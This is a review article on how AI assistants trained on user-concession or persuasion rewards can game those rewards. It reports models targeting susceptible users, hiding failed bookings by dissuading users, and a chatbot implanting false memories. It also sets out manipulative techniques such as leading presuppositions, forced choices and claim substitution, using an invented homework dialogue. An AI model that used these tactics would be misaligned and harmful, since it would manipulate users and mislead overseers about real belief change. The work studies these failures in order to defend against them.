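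Average scores are misleading when a model targets only some users. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). A developer who tracks the share of backed concessions across all users could similarly miss the problem if the assistant gets empty concessions only from the most deferential users.

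Williams and colleagues also tried a second detector, using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each update. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking conversations the harm took a different form. The model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking. When one user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but wondered if the subtitles would be tiring, the model agreed that they could be and suggested trying a trailer first, instead of admitting that the booking tool had failed. Training had favoured harmful behaviour that the filter missed. Mixing in standard safety data was worse in one respect, because it improved the model's benchmark scores while doing little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data.

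The main limit of these experiments is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harm. The results therefore show what training can do when such users exist, but not how common they are. A simulated user may also be easier to win over than a person. The experiments rewarded approval, which pushes an assistant to agree with the user, while a reward for concessions pushes it to make the user agree. The results are still relevant because, in both cases, some users give the rewarded response too easily and the policy can find out who they are.

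### An earlier study with human evaluators

Williams and colleagues did not test real people but cited a study that did. In that study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a model on a reward that stands in for people's judgements. Human evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer, either an argument about a long story or a computer program, was correct.

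Training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The evaluators' error rate on the story questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a reward model built for the task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general one. Their error rate on the programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. This initially looked like direct evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead their evaluators.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found serious problems in the original paper's code. (Carroll also co-led the study of simulated users.) The reward model for the story questions never saw the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained saw only the opening of each story, and by GPT-4o's estimate about 86–88% of these extracts were too short to determine the answer. With the full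 text, a newer model and revised prompts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. The critics repeated only the version with the general reward model and did not rerun the human study.

The original researchers replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because human judges often can't check a long source either. Even so, the critique makes the study weak evidence about RLHF in general. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

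The disputed set-up is close to a belief-revision reward. A reward model that can't see the story has to judge an argument by how it sounds, just as a detector that can't see the private report has to judge a change of mind by how it sounds. But missing information doesn't always lead to gaming. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again and kept their other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

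### The same hidden answers, different acceptance rates

A developer might hope to avoid all this by rewarding something closer to belief than the user's words. Liu and colleagues partly did this in their October 2026 persuasion experiment. Their training method, PROBE-RPO, rewarded both a simulated user's final decision and its answers to hidden questions. In their simulation, PersuArena, each user has a concealed reason to resist, such as a firm conviction or a dislike of being pressured.

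The model playing the user runs twice in each turn, once to write its visible reply and once to answer three questions, or *probes*, in a copy of the conversation that the persuader never sees. The probes ask whether the persuader has understood the simulated user's worries, whether it is persuasive, and whether the simulated user feels more open to the proposal than before. Each probe's score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", so it runs from −1 to +1. The probed belief B is the average of the three scores. If B rises from −0.2 to +0.4 in a turn, the persuader's reward is half the difference, or 0.3. Over a whole conversation the rewards add up to (final B − initial B)/2, so a persuader can't increase its total just by talking for longer.

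The total reward is the reward for the outcome plus λ times the sum of the rewards based on the hidden answers. When λ is 0, the hidden answers have no effect, and a larger λ gives them more influence. The researchers trained one persuader at each of three values of λ and tested several saved versions on 120 new scenarios. For each persuader, the table shows the saved version that won the most full acceptances.

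| λ | Average final B | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | Conversations with final B above 0.5 | Full acceptance among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.56 | 35.8% | 20.8% | 70.0% | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | +0.67 | 52.5% | 20.8% | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| 1 | +0.67 | 30.0% | 34.2% | 75.8% | 38.5% |

In tests of PROBE-RPO and the untrained models, B began at an average of about −0.96. The persuaders trained with λ at 0.5 and at 1 ended at the same average B but won full acceptance at very different rates. Similarly, in the invented example, adding a request to the plain argument doubled the number of concessions but left the number of real changes the same.

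To find the cause, the researchers labelled 5,108 of the persuaders' messages. Messages that set out who would do what, and by when, raised the chance of acceptance by 16.4 percentage points but did worst on the hidden questions. Open questions about the user's concerns did best on the hidden questions and had no clear effect on acceptance. A persuader that relied on concrete plans could therefore get more acceptances for the same amount of openness.

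The acceptance rate during training was a poor guide to performance on new scenarios. It peaked at 58.3% with λ at 1 and 52.1% with λ at 0.5, so a developer relying on it would have chosen λ = 1, the version that did worst on new scenarios. The test conversations could last ten turns instead of six and more often had high stakes, which may explain some of the reversal.

For a belief-revision reward, the result shows that two policies can have very different concession rates even when a separate measure of the user's state is the same. It doesn't show a policy winning acceptance from users whose hidden answers stayed negative. Across PROBE-RPO and the untrained models, the hidden answers predicted acceptance fairly well. The gap between the two persuaders is also much smaller, at 73.3% and 64.2%, when conditional acceptances are counted as well as full ones. In a conditional acceptance, the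 simulated user is mostly convinced but wants to check one outside item, such as a document or a price.

It is also doubtful that the probes measure belief in the relevant sense. Two are about the persuader, one is about openness to a proposal, and none is about whether a claim is true. Accepting a proposal is a decision to act, and a clear plan can be a good reason to accept, so the extra acceptances weren't necessarily empty. Liu and colleagues trained only one persuader at each value of λ, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between training runs. The same language model produced both the replies and the hidden answers, and nobody has tested whether people would respond to these persuaders the same way.

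## Simulated users who concede too easily

Most of the trained persuaders described so far learned by talking to language models instead of people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj et al., 2026) gives the usual reasons for training with simulated users: they are cheap, they can hold any number of conversations, and no real person has to deal with a half-trained model.

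A policy trained with a simulated user learns whatever works on that user. With a belief-revision reward, the simulated user determines both how the conversation continues and, by conceding or not, what the assistant scores. If it concedes more often to confident assertions than to careful arguments, while people do the reverse, training will favour the assertions. A simulated user that conceded to everything would do less damage than one that conceded to the wrong messages, because every conversation in a group would score the same and the algorithm would have nothing to reinforce.

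### Simulated users compared with people

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user, then asked 283 people to chat with the assistants and say which they preferred. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person. The assistant trained with it earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained original only 51% of the time, no better than chance. Another simulated user was the same language model, trained further on messages that real people had typed to chatbots. People preferred the assistant trained with this one to the original 58% of the time. The experiment rewarded general helpfulness, not concessions, but it shows that gains against a role-playing model can disappear with real users.

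Role-playing models also tend to be too cooperative. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on customer-service tasks carried out with an AI agent. When the agent made a mistake, simulated users tended to change course quietly, while people pushed back. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, the best simulated user scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when separate groups of people were scored against each other.

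More capable models were not reliably more lifelike, and neither were the four models fine-tuned to imitate users or human behaviour, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Suh and colleagues' most effective simulated user ran on one of those four, UserLM-8B. Developers therefore can't assume that a simulated user that does well on one task will behave like people on another.

### How people's beliefs move during a conversation

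*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studies how people change their minds over several turns. In the paper's system, PersuasionTrace, 255 people each rated their agreement with one claim from 0 to 100 and then discussed it with GPT-5. GPT-5 argued for the claim if the initial rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise. Participants rated their agreement again after each of GPT-5's messages and once more at the end.

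The clearest evidence comes from 84 people who all discussed the claim "Social media are making people stupid". A clustering algorithm sorted them into two groups by their ratings. One group of 44 people barely changed their ratings, ending an average of about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. The other 40 shifted a lot early on, then partly reversed, and ended about 44 points closer on average.

Across both groups, the 84 people moved about 23 points on average. A simulated user that always moved 23 points would match that average but behave like neither group. Because of the drift back, rewarding the largest shift at any point in the conversation would also give the assistant credit for some change that is gone by the end.

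The two groups may not be two kinds of people, because the researchers told the algorithm to find two, and they say the total amount of movement largely explains the split. The samples were also small. Apart from these 84 people, there were 32 in the standard text condition, 24 in the audio condition, and 9 in the control group, which discussed an unrelated topic. Another 106 people discussed decisions in their own lives. Moore and colleagues warn that asking for a rating after every message may affect the answers. They also allowed GPT-5 to lie, so the ratings measure how far people moved, but not whether they had good reasons to.

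### A persuader with no arguments

Moore and colleagues then compared three simulated users. The first was an ordinary language model told to play the person being persuaded. The second had the same role, but its instructions also described how the claim related to several other beliefs. The third stored those beliefs in a Bayesian network, which links statements by conditional probabilities. For example, someone who believes that short videos reduce attention spans is more likely to believe that social media are making people stupid.

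At each turn of the network version, a language model splits the persuader's message into separate points. It scores each point for how clearly it supports the persuader's side, which beliefs it is relevant to, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or credibility. A program then updates the network, and a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. If a point supports the persuader's side, the update multiplies the weight of a relevant belief by

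1 + f × u

Here u runs from 0 to 1 and measures how clearly the point supports the persuader. The force f combines relevance with rhetorical strength. If f is 0.5 and u is 0.8, the odds of the belief rise by a factor of 1.4, which raises confidence from 30% to 37.5%. If a point has no rhetorical strength, f is 0 and confidence doesn't change.

To test whether the simulated users responded to arguments at all, the researchers wrote a "naive" persuader that every turn repeats "This proposition is true", followed by the claim, or "This proposition is false" when arguing against it. They measured how far this persuader and GPT-5 each moved the simulated users' beliefs, on a scale from 0 to 1, using the same claims and the same range of starting beliefs. The *naive excess* is the naive persuader's effect minus GPT-5's, so it is positive when repetition moved a simulated user more than GPT-5's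 arguments did.

They also ranked the naive persuader against five leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, across 27 claims. In a separate test, they matched conversations for and against the same claim. If a simulated user started at 0.01 when the persuader argued for a claim, it started at 0.99 when the persuader argued against it. The last column gives the average gap between how far the user moved in each of the two conversations.

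| Simulated user | Naive excess | Naive persuader's rank out of 6 | For-and-against gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | +0.076 | 2nd | 0.154 |
| Language model told about related beliefs | +0.098 | 1st | 0.236 |
| Bayesian network | −0.069 | 6th | 0.077 |

In one conversation, the ordinary model's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet started at 0.03. It stayed there after GPT-5's arguments but rose to 0.92 after the naive persuader's. In a matched pair of conversations about voting rights for felons, the model that was told about related beliefs went from 0.01 to 0.93 when the persuader argued for those rights. When the persuader argued against them, the model started at 0.99 and stayed there.

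Nobody trained a policy in these tests, but the rankings suggest that an assistant trained with either of the first two simulated users could drop its arguments, repeat its conclusion and still outscore most of the leading models.

The Bayesian network's success is less impressive than it looks because the network was more or less built to pass this test. Its update rule gives little weight to a message that contains no logic, emotion or credibility. The researchers also never tried the naive persuader on people. Bare repetition would presumably move people less than GPT-5 did, but there is no human figure for comparison.

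The three simulated users performed almost equally well in a more direct comparison with people. The researchers started each one from the beliefs of actual participants and measured how far its final beliefs and belief changes differed from those of people who had started with similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for each of the two language models. Using another person with similar starting beliefs to make the prediction gave an error of 0.151.

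The language models therefore looked about as realistic as the network in this comparison, but they failed badly with the naive persuader. That is worrying for training because a policy may produce messages that no persuader used when the developer compared the simulated user with people.

### What persuades people and what persuades models

Models also respond differently to ordinary arguments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta from the poster. Eight language models played the poster and judged separately whether each reply had changed their view.

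Half of the replies had succeeded, so a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time. Their agreement with the posters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

Some models were much easier to persuade than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 84% of the replies that had changed the poster's view and 75% of those that hadn't. GLM-4.7 accepted about 38% and 27%, respectively. A simulated user built on GLM-4.7 would therefore concede far less often than one built on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but it would be only slightly better at telling the two kinds of reply apart.

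The instructions also affected how often the models conceded. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it accepted only 24% of the successful replies and 17% of the unsuccessful ones. All eight models were harder to persuade in this role. The researchers suggest that a model playing the poster is more likely to concede because the argument is addressed to it.

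People and models also differed in what persuaded them. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both, but replies that brought in new material did better with people, while replies that shared more words with the original post did better with models. Appeals to credibility also influenced models more than people. In the PersuasionTrace data, people shifted their views less when GPT-5 emphasized its own credibility more, although that result comes from only 32 people and doesn't establish cause. A policy trained to persuade models might learn to restate the user's points and emphasize its own expertise, neither of which seems especially likely to help real users.

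The models agreed with one another more than with the posters, so a second simulated user may share the first one's weakness. Testing a policy on a second simulated user is still useful, because ToMAP's gains depended on which model played the user.

The low agreement with people partly reflects how hard the task is. The models had no information about the posters beyond the post itself, and some of the "unsuccessful" replies may have changed the poster's mind later in the discussion. Chen and colleagues did not ask other people to make the same predictions, so we don't know how much better a human stranger would have done.

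### Training a simulated user to resist

In PersuArena, each simulated user has a fixed reason to resist. In *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead train the simulated user together with the assistant, so that the simulated user learns to resist unless a change of mind is warranted. They call this method mentalized adversarial self-play (MASP).

MASP describes the simulated user's state of mind with short texts about its beliefs, desires and intentions, plus numbers for its receptivity, confidence and mood. A model estimates this state from the conversation, and an encoder turns it into a vector z. In the main test, where the assistant asks for a donation to Save the Children, the target state is a user who trusts the charity and intends to donate now. Progress s is 0 at the user's starting state and 1 at the target, and Δs is the change in one turn.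 The two rewards are

assistant's reward = w₁Δs − w₂‖ẑ − z‖²

simulated user's reward = −w₁Δs + w₃q

The assistant gets more reward for moving the user towards the target and loses some if ẑ, its estimate of the user's state, is far from z. The simulated user gets more reward for not moving, but it also gets a score q from a language model that judges whether its reply was rational. The score is 1 if the reply was rational, −1 if it wasn't, and 0 if the judge's answer was unusable. In the charity task, w₁ is 1, w₂ is 0.25 and w₃ is 0.5.

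Suppose the assistant gives a good reason to donate, and accepting it would raise s by 0.3. If the simulated user accepts and the judge approves, the simulated user earns −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2. If it refuses and the judge calls that irrational, it earns −0.5. Now suppose the assistant gives no good reason. The simulated user earns −0.8 if it accepts and the judge calls that irrational, and 0.5 if it refuses and the judge approves. So the simulated user does best by accepting good reasons and refusing bad ones, as long as the judge can tell them apart. If the judge would approve of either response, refusing earns more.

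In the three other tasks (emotional support, empathy and bargaining), the researchers set w₃ to 0. This meant they rewarded the simulated user only for resisting, not for being rational, and penalised it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Only the charity task therefore tests the effect of rewarding rational resistance.

### Success and rational success

Liu, Zhang and colleagues report how often the simulated user agreed to donate within eight turns. Their stricter measure, *rationality-constrained success*, also requires q to average at least 0.7 up to the point where the user agrees. If the user agrees within six turns, a single irrational reply makes the conversation fail this measure.

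The table shows the results for the larger of their two models in 99 test conversations. The "soft" user imitates people in recorded conversations, and MASP trained the "hard" user to resist.

| Assistant | Simulated user | Success | Rationality-constrained success | Share of successes that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on example conversations | Soft | 0.616 | 0.384 | 62% |
| Trained only on example conversations | Hard | 0.576 | 0.455 | 79% |
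| MASP | Soft | 0.859 | 0.556 | 65% |
| MASP | Hard | 0.788 | 0.566 | 72% |
| MASP without its warm-up | Soft | 0.828 | 0.283 | 34% |

With the soft user, MASP won 85 donations, but only 55 passed the stricter test. A reward based only on agreement would have counted all 85 as successes. Some of the other 30 donations may still have been made for good reasons. The judge also marks unreasonable refusals as irrational, so a user who stubbornly rejected a good argument and later donated for a good reason could fail the test.

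MASP clearly increased the number of donations, but the share that passed rose only from 62% to 65% with the soft user and fell from 79% to 72% with the hard one. With the hard user, the improvement in rationality-constrained success over the assistant trained only on examples was small enough to be due to chance.

The last row is the clearest warning. The full system includes a warm-up routine that introduces the charity and finds out what the user thinks before asking for money. Without this routine, the assistant won almost as many donations, and in slightly fewer turns, but only about a third of them passed. The success rate alone would hardly have revealed the problem. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the assistant had found a shortcut by asking for a commitment before giving the user enough reason to make one.

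### What a judge of rationality can miss

The judge sees the task, the simulated user's estimated state of mind and the latest exchange. Its instructions define a rational user as one who changes their mind when the assistant gives "a concrete and honest reason" and otherwise resists. But the judge can't always tell an honest reason from an invented one.

It also judges whether the reply makes sense, not whether the reasons caused it. The estimated state of mind is supposed to help with this, but another model has to infer it from the same conversation.

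People who checked 425 of the simulated user's replies agreed with the judge on 91.8% of them (kappa 0.80). This is good evidence that the judge evaluates these conversations much as people do, but it could still make the same mistakes as people, and it may do worse on replies from a model trained to score well with it. The hard user in the charity task was trained with this same judge, so some of its higher rationality scores may come from learning to write replies that the judge scores highly.

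In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict what a person would say next, using another model's score for how closely its answer matched the real reply. The scores kept rising, but the trained model became long-winded and excessively agreeable. In blind comparisons with real replies, judges preferred the original model's replies 36.5% of the time and never preferred those of the models trained on the scores. They preferred the replies of a model trained directly on real replies about 47% of the time. The scoring model was small, and a much stronger one was harder to exploit, but a simulated user trained on a model's scores still needs to be compared with people.

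Liu, Zhang and colleagues show that MASP produces an assistant that does better against tougher simulated users, which is useful. But they did not test it with real users, and their results don't show whether the simulated users resist for the reasons people would.

### An acceptance test for a simulated user

Before training on a simulated user, a developer should test whether repetition alone persuades it. She can run the same claims and starting beliefs with a persuader that only repeats its conclusion and with one that gives real arguments, then compare the concessions and the changes in the simulated user's hidden ratings. If repetition works about as well as argument, she shouldn't train on that simulated user. It would also be worth trying the repetitive persuader on some real people to see how much movement to expect. Moore and colleagues paid $2.50 per text conversation, so 100 conversations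 would cost $250 in participant payments.

The next check is to argue for and against the same claims from mirrored starting beliefs, and compare how far the simulated user moves each way. On questions of taste or value, a large gap suggests that the simulated user has its own leanings and will reward the assistant for arguing one side. But on questions of fact, there should be a gap. A simulated user should be easier to convince that cooking chicken kills bacteria than that it doesn't, and one that moved equally far in both cases would be rewarding the assistant for misinformation.

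Finally, the developer should compare the simulated users with people who discuss the same claims with the same persuader. Besides the average change, she should check that the simulated users vary much as people do in whether they move at all substantially, how early they change their minds, and how much they drift back. Low prediction error doesn't establish this, because a simulated user that always gives an average response can predict individuals fairly well without being as varied as they are.

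These checks can rule out a bad simulated user, but they can't cover every message a policy might discover during training. The developer should therefore repeat them with messages from the partly trained assistant, and still audit the final policy separately.

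## Leading questions and reframing that produce apparent updates

A user who would not be persuaded by repetition may still agree with an assistant because of how it words its questions, or because it has replaced her claim with a different one. There is no record of which techniques a model trained on this reward would learn, but several would clearly earn reward, given how detectors work. They are easiest to recognise in invented examples.

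### Questions that make agreement easier

The most obvious technique is to ask for the concession. After making its case about rinsing raw chicken, the assistant adds, "Have I changed your mind?" The reply "yes, you have" matches a phrase list, and a model acting as judge can treat it as direct evidence. The question isn't especially misleading, and someone who has changed her mind can answer it honestly. But it also prompts an answer from people who would otherwise have said nothing, and some of them will say yes out of politeness.

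An assistant can use a *presupposition* to assume its conclusion within a question about something else, as in "Now that you see how rinsing spreads bacteria, what will you do with your next chicken?" If the user replies "put it straight in the pan, I guess", she hasn't challenged the assumption. To reject it, she would have to interrupt the conversation and dispute something the assistant hadn't asked about. A detector given both the question and her answer will probably count the assumption as accepted.

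In a *forced choice*, every option requires the user to give up her original claim. For example, the assistant might ask, "Would you rather stop rinsing altogether, or just rinse less often?" Whichever she picks, the transcript shows her moving away from her original position, even if she would have kept it had the assistant offered that option.

Answers to questions that begin "wouldn't you agree" can be ambiguous even to a careful reader. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a "yes" to such a question doesn't always indicate agreement. A "no" can be just as unclear. If the assistant asks "Wouldn't you agree that rinsing is pointless?", a user who types "no" may be rejecting the claim or agreeing that there is no point.

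An assistant can also make agreement the quickest way to end the conversation. It might say, "If that makes sense, we can leave it there. Otherwise I can take you through the research." A user who disagrees then gets another long message. The assistant could do the same thing without saying so, by answering every objection at length and stopping as soon as the user gives in. The detector would record a discussion that ended in a concession. This may be the hardest technique to spot, because each message can be accurate and polite.

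### Changing the claim under discussion

Other techniques change what the conversation is about without changing the user's belief. One is to collect several small agreements and present them as a large one: "You agree that water splashes, that sinks get dirty and that cooking kills germs. So you've rethought how you prepare chicken." The user may have believed all three things for years, but a detector that adds up accepted points would still record three steps towards the assistant's position. This kind of scoring overstated belief change in the climate debates run by Siahkamari and colleagues. Sound arguments also move through small agreed steps, but here the assistant's mistake is to announce the conclusion without asking the user about it.

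It can also restate her claim more strongly than she holds it. Suppose she says that rinsing makes chicken a bit safer, and the assistant replies, "So you believe rinsing makes raw chicken completely safe?" She answers, "No, not completely." She has only repeated her view, but a detector that takes the assistant's paraphrase as her starting point will read the qualification as a retreat. (Attributing to users views they never held at all goes a step further and raises problems of its own.)

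The assistant can also do the opposite and replace her claim with a weaker one that she already accepts. "Would you at least accept that rinsing is no substitute for cooking?" "Of course." A judge looking for agreement with the assistant will find it in this answer, although someone can believe both that cooking is essential and that rinsing helps a little. If the assistant also overstates the user's original claim, the apparent change can be very large, because she seems to start further from the assistant than she did and to end up closer than she is.

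### A conversation in which nothing moves

The following invented conversation has nine messages and combines most of these techniques. Before it starts, a mother privately rates the sentence "Primary schools should stop setting homework" at 80 out of 100. She then types that sentence to the assistant and adds, "My son does worksheets for an hour every night and ends up in tears."

The assistant replies, "That sounds hard. So you feel that nothing children do at home helps them learn?" This is sympathetic, but it exaggerates her view, which was only about homework. She answers, "Well, not nothing. We read together and he's come on a lot." She is correcting the assistant, but a judge that took the exaggeration as her original view would already record some change in it.

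"Good point," the assistant writes. "So practice at home can help, as long as it's short and enjoyable?" The assistant is now asking about practice at home in general, and she has just given an example of it herself. She replies, "Yes, definitely," which is her most enthusiastic message, but she believed this all along.

The assistant then combines a presupposition with a forced choice: "Now that you see homework can be valuable, would you say the problem is homework itself, or just badly designed homework?" She had agreed about reading with her son, not about homework, but any direct answer leaves the assumption unchallenged. "Badly designed, I guess," she replies. She might think that schools will keep designing homework badly and so should stop assigning it, but neither option lets her say so.

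At ten at night, the assistant summarizes her answers and asks her to concede, which would let her end the conversation: "So you've gone from wanting to scrap homework to wanting better homework. Have I changed your mind? If not, I can go through the research with you." She types, "Ha, ok, you've changed my mind. Good night!" Afterwards, she privately rates her original sentence at 80 again.

The table compares her private ratings of three sentences with the ratings that someone might infer from the transcript.

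| Sentence | Private rating before | Private rating after | Inferred from the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary schools should stop setting homework | 80 | 80 | 80, falling to 30 |
| Nothing children do at home helps them learn | 5 | 5 | 95, falling to 5 |
| Some practice at home helps children learn | 90 | 90 | 10, rising to 90 |

A list of concession phrases would match her last message, and a model acting as judge would find several other signs of change. Even a private rating can mislead if the developer collects it only at the end and infers the starting point from the conversation. She would rate the exaggerated sentence at 5, and the assistant would get credit for lowering her rating by 90 points, even though she never held the inferred starting position.

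### How question wording affects what people report

The best-known evidence on leading questions comes from eyewitness research. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, replacing "hit" with another verb for some students. The average estimate was 40.8 mph with "smashed", 39.3 with "collided", 38.1 with "bumped", 34.0 with "hit" and 31.8 with "contacted". The verb affected estimates more than the actual speed did. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds between 20 and 40 mph, and the average estimates for those films differed by less than 4 mph.

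The verb might only have swayed the guesses of students who were unsure. To see whether the verb also affected memory, Loftus and Palmer showed another film to 150 students. They asked 50 of them about speed with "smashed" and 50 with "hit", and didn't ask the other 50 about speed. The film showed no broken glass, but a week later 16 of the "smashed" group said they had seen some, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group not asked about speed.

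This result has been hard to repeat. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, tested 1,204 people and found no overall effect of the verb on speed estimates, even when they compared "smashed" with "contacted". They also list several earlier failures to replicate the effect. It tended to appear among participants who had written shorter descriptions of the accident beforehand, a pattern they noticed in an exploratory analysis and found again in a new sample. They suggest that a richer memory of an event protects people from suggestive wording. If opinions work similarly, a user who has set out her view in detail will be harder to lead than one who has typed a single line.

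Even the original procedure is uncertain. Zwaan's *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope* describes preparations for a replication in about 20 languages and reports Loftus's recollection that the students may have heard glass breaking. If they all heard it, the sound alone can't explain the difference between the groups, but it would make it less likely that one word led students to invent the broken glass.

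The evidence is stronger for questions that introduce a false detail. Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer* summarises a 1975 study in which Loftus asked some witnesses a question that mentioned "the barn", although the film contained no barn. Later, 17.3% of them reported seeing a barn, compared with 2.7% of witnesses whose question hadn't mentioned one. Like "now that you see", the phrase "the barn" makes a question hard to answer without accepting its assumption, in this case that there was a barn.

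But a changed answer doesn't always mean a changed memory. Simply Psychology also describes a 1985 experiment in which McCloskey and Zaragoza showed participants slides of a theft that included a hammer, then gave some of them a description that called it a wrench. When asked to choose between a hammer and a screwdriver, 66% of the misled group correctly chose the hammer, close to the 69% of participants who hadn't read the false description. If the description had erased the memory, far more of the misled group would have had to guess. A test that offered the wrench might have made their memories look much more altered than they were.

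In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) had participants watch a car accident made in a video game and later read statements from supposed fellow witnesses, some of which misdescribed a traffic sign. Misled participants chose the correct sign less often. When the researchers offered four options instead of two and let participants bet points on their confidence, the effect was smaller but still there. They conclude that people were partly giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. However, the experiment changed the options and the incentives together, so it is uncertain how much of the effect this explains.

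### A chatbot that misled witnesses

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested the effect of leading questions from an AI chatbot. They showed a silent video of an armed robbery to 200 people in four groups of 50. One group went straight to the memory test. Another first filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the five was about a camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. A third group got the same questions from a scripted chatbot. The fourth got them from a GPT-4 chatbot, which also commented on each answer and, on the researchers' instructions, supported wrong answers to the misleading questions.

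Everyone then rated whether they had seen the false details, on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". The table shows how often their answers fell on the "yes" side.

| Before the memory test | False memories straight away | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Misleading questions on a form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| The same questions from a scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
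| The same questions from GPT-4, with comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

At first, people who talked to the GPT-4 chatbot had about 3.4 times as many false memories as people who were asked no questions. A week later, the ratio was 1.8, because the rate among people who were asked no questions had nearly doubled, even though no one had misled them. Much of the immediate effect came from the questions alone, which added 10.8 percentage points. Asking them through a scripted chatbot instead of a form added another 5.2 points, which could be due to chance, and the GPT-4 chatbot's comments added 9.6.

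One participant told the chatbot they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo. It replied that this didn't match its records and that only a small percentage of people had noticed. None of the robbers had a tattoo, but the participant later reported seeing one. Unlike in the homework conversation, where the concession was empty, the private report did change here, and the chatbot had offered only false claims about its records and what other people had noticed.

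The chatbot had some advantages that an ordinary assistant lacks, since participants believed it was a police interviewer and the researchers had told it to mislead them. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) extended the work from a crime scene to an article, which 180 people read. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, or discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot led to significantly higher rates of false recollection.

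Repetition adds to the effect. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment in which people watched a film of a burglary and then encountered false details once or three times during questioning. They were more likely to accept the details they had encountered three times. An assistant that keeps repeating its own version of a user's claim may likewise make the user more likely to accept it, though the experiment didn't test opinions.

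### Memories and opinions

We can't use the percentages from memory experiments to estimate how often leading questions change opinions. A researcher can check a memory against the film, and a witness who comes to remember a car that wasn't there has become less accurate. There is no similar record for checking an opinion. If a mother thinks differently about homework after a leading question, the question may have drawn her attention to something she had overlooked, which can be a good reason to change her mind. She can also go back over her reasons, while a witness can't watch the robbery again. The memory experiments do show that wording and feedback can change what people report, even when no one gives them an argument.

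Survey research deals more directly with opinions. It has studied *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with a statement or answer "yes" regardless of the content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* cites a 1999 estimate that the effect is around 10%. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2023) randomly gave people opposite versions of the same yes-or-no questions. They found that acquiescence could inflate estimates of how many people held some conspiracy beliefs by more than 50%. A 50% increase would make a belief held by 20% of people appear to be held by 30%.

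YouGov, introducing two of its own survey experiments, sets out the argument that people are more inclined to agree when they know little about a topic or have no firm opinion on it. The tendency may therefore be strongest in the cases where it would help an assistant most. However, some apparent acquiescence is only carelessness. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* traces one relationship in this kind of data to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, and concludes that attention checks alone don't fully solve the problem. A developer who collects private reports from paid participants could have the same problem.

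### Good teachers also ask leading questions

Penalising every leading question would be a mistake, because teachers have long used them. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy how to draw a square with twice the area of another. The boy suggests doubling the sides, and Socrates gets him to work out that this makes the area four times as large. The boy then tries sides one and a half times as long, which also fails. Socrates draws the diagonal of the original square and leads him, mostly through questions that he answers with "yes", to see that a square built on the diagonal has twice the area.

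Socrates leads the boy in this conversation, and a detector would find plenty of agreement in it. But the boy made his early mistakes on his own, and he could check each step by counting the squares in the drawing. Socrates also doesn't treat the final "yes" as proof of knowledge. He says the boy's new opinions are still like a dream, and that the boy will come to know the matter if someone asks him about it many times and in many ways.

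Motivational interviewing is a harder comparison. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed this style of counselling for people who are unsure whether to change a habit such as heavy drinking. The counsellor asks open questions, repeats back what clients say and encourages them to voice their own reasons for change. Some counsellors also deliberately overstate a client's position, asking "So your drinking causes no problems at all?", and the client often answers that it does cause a few.

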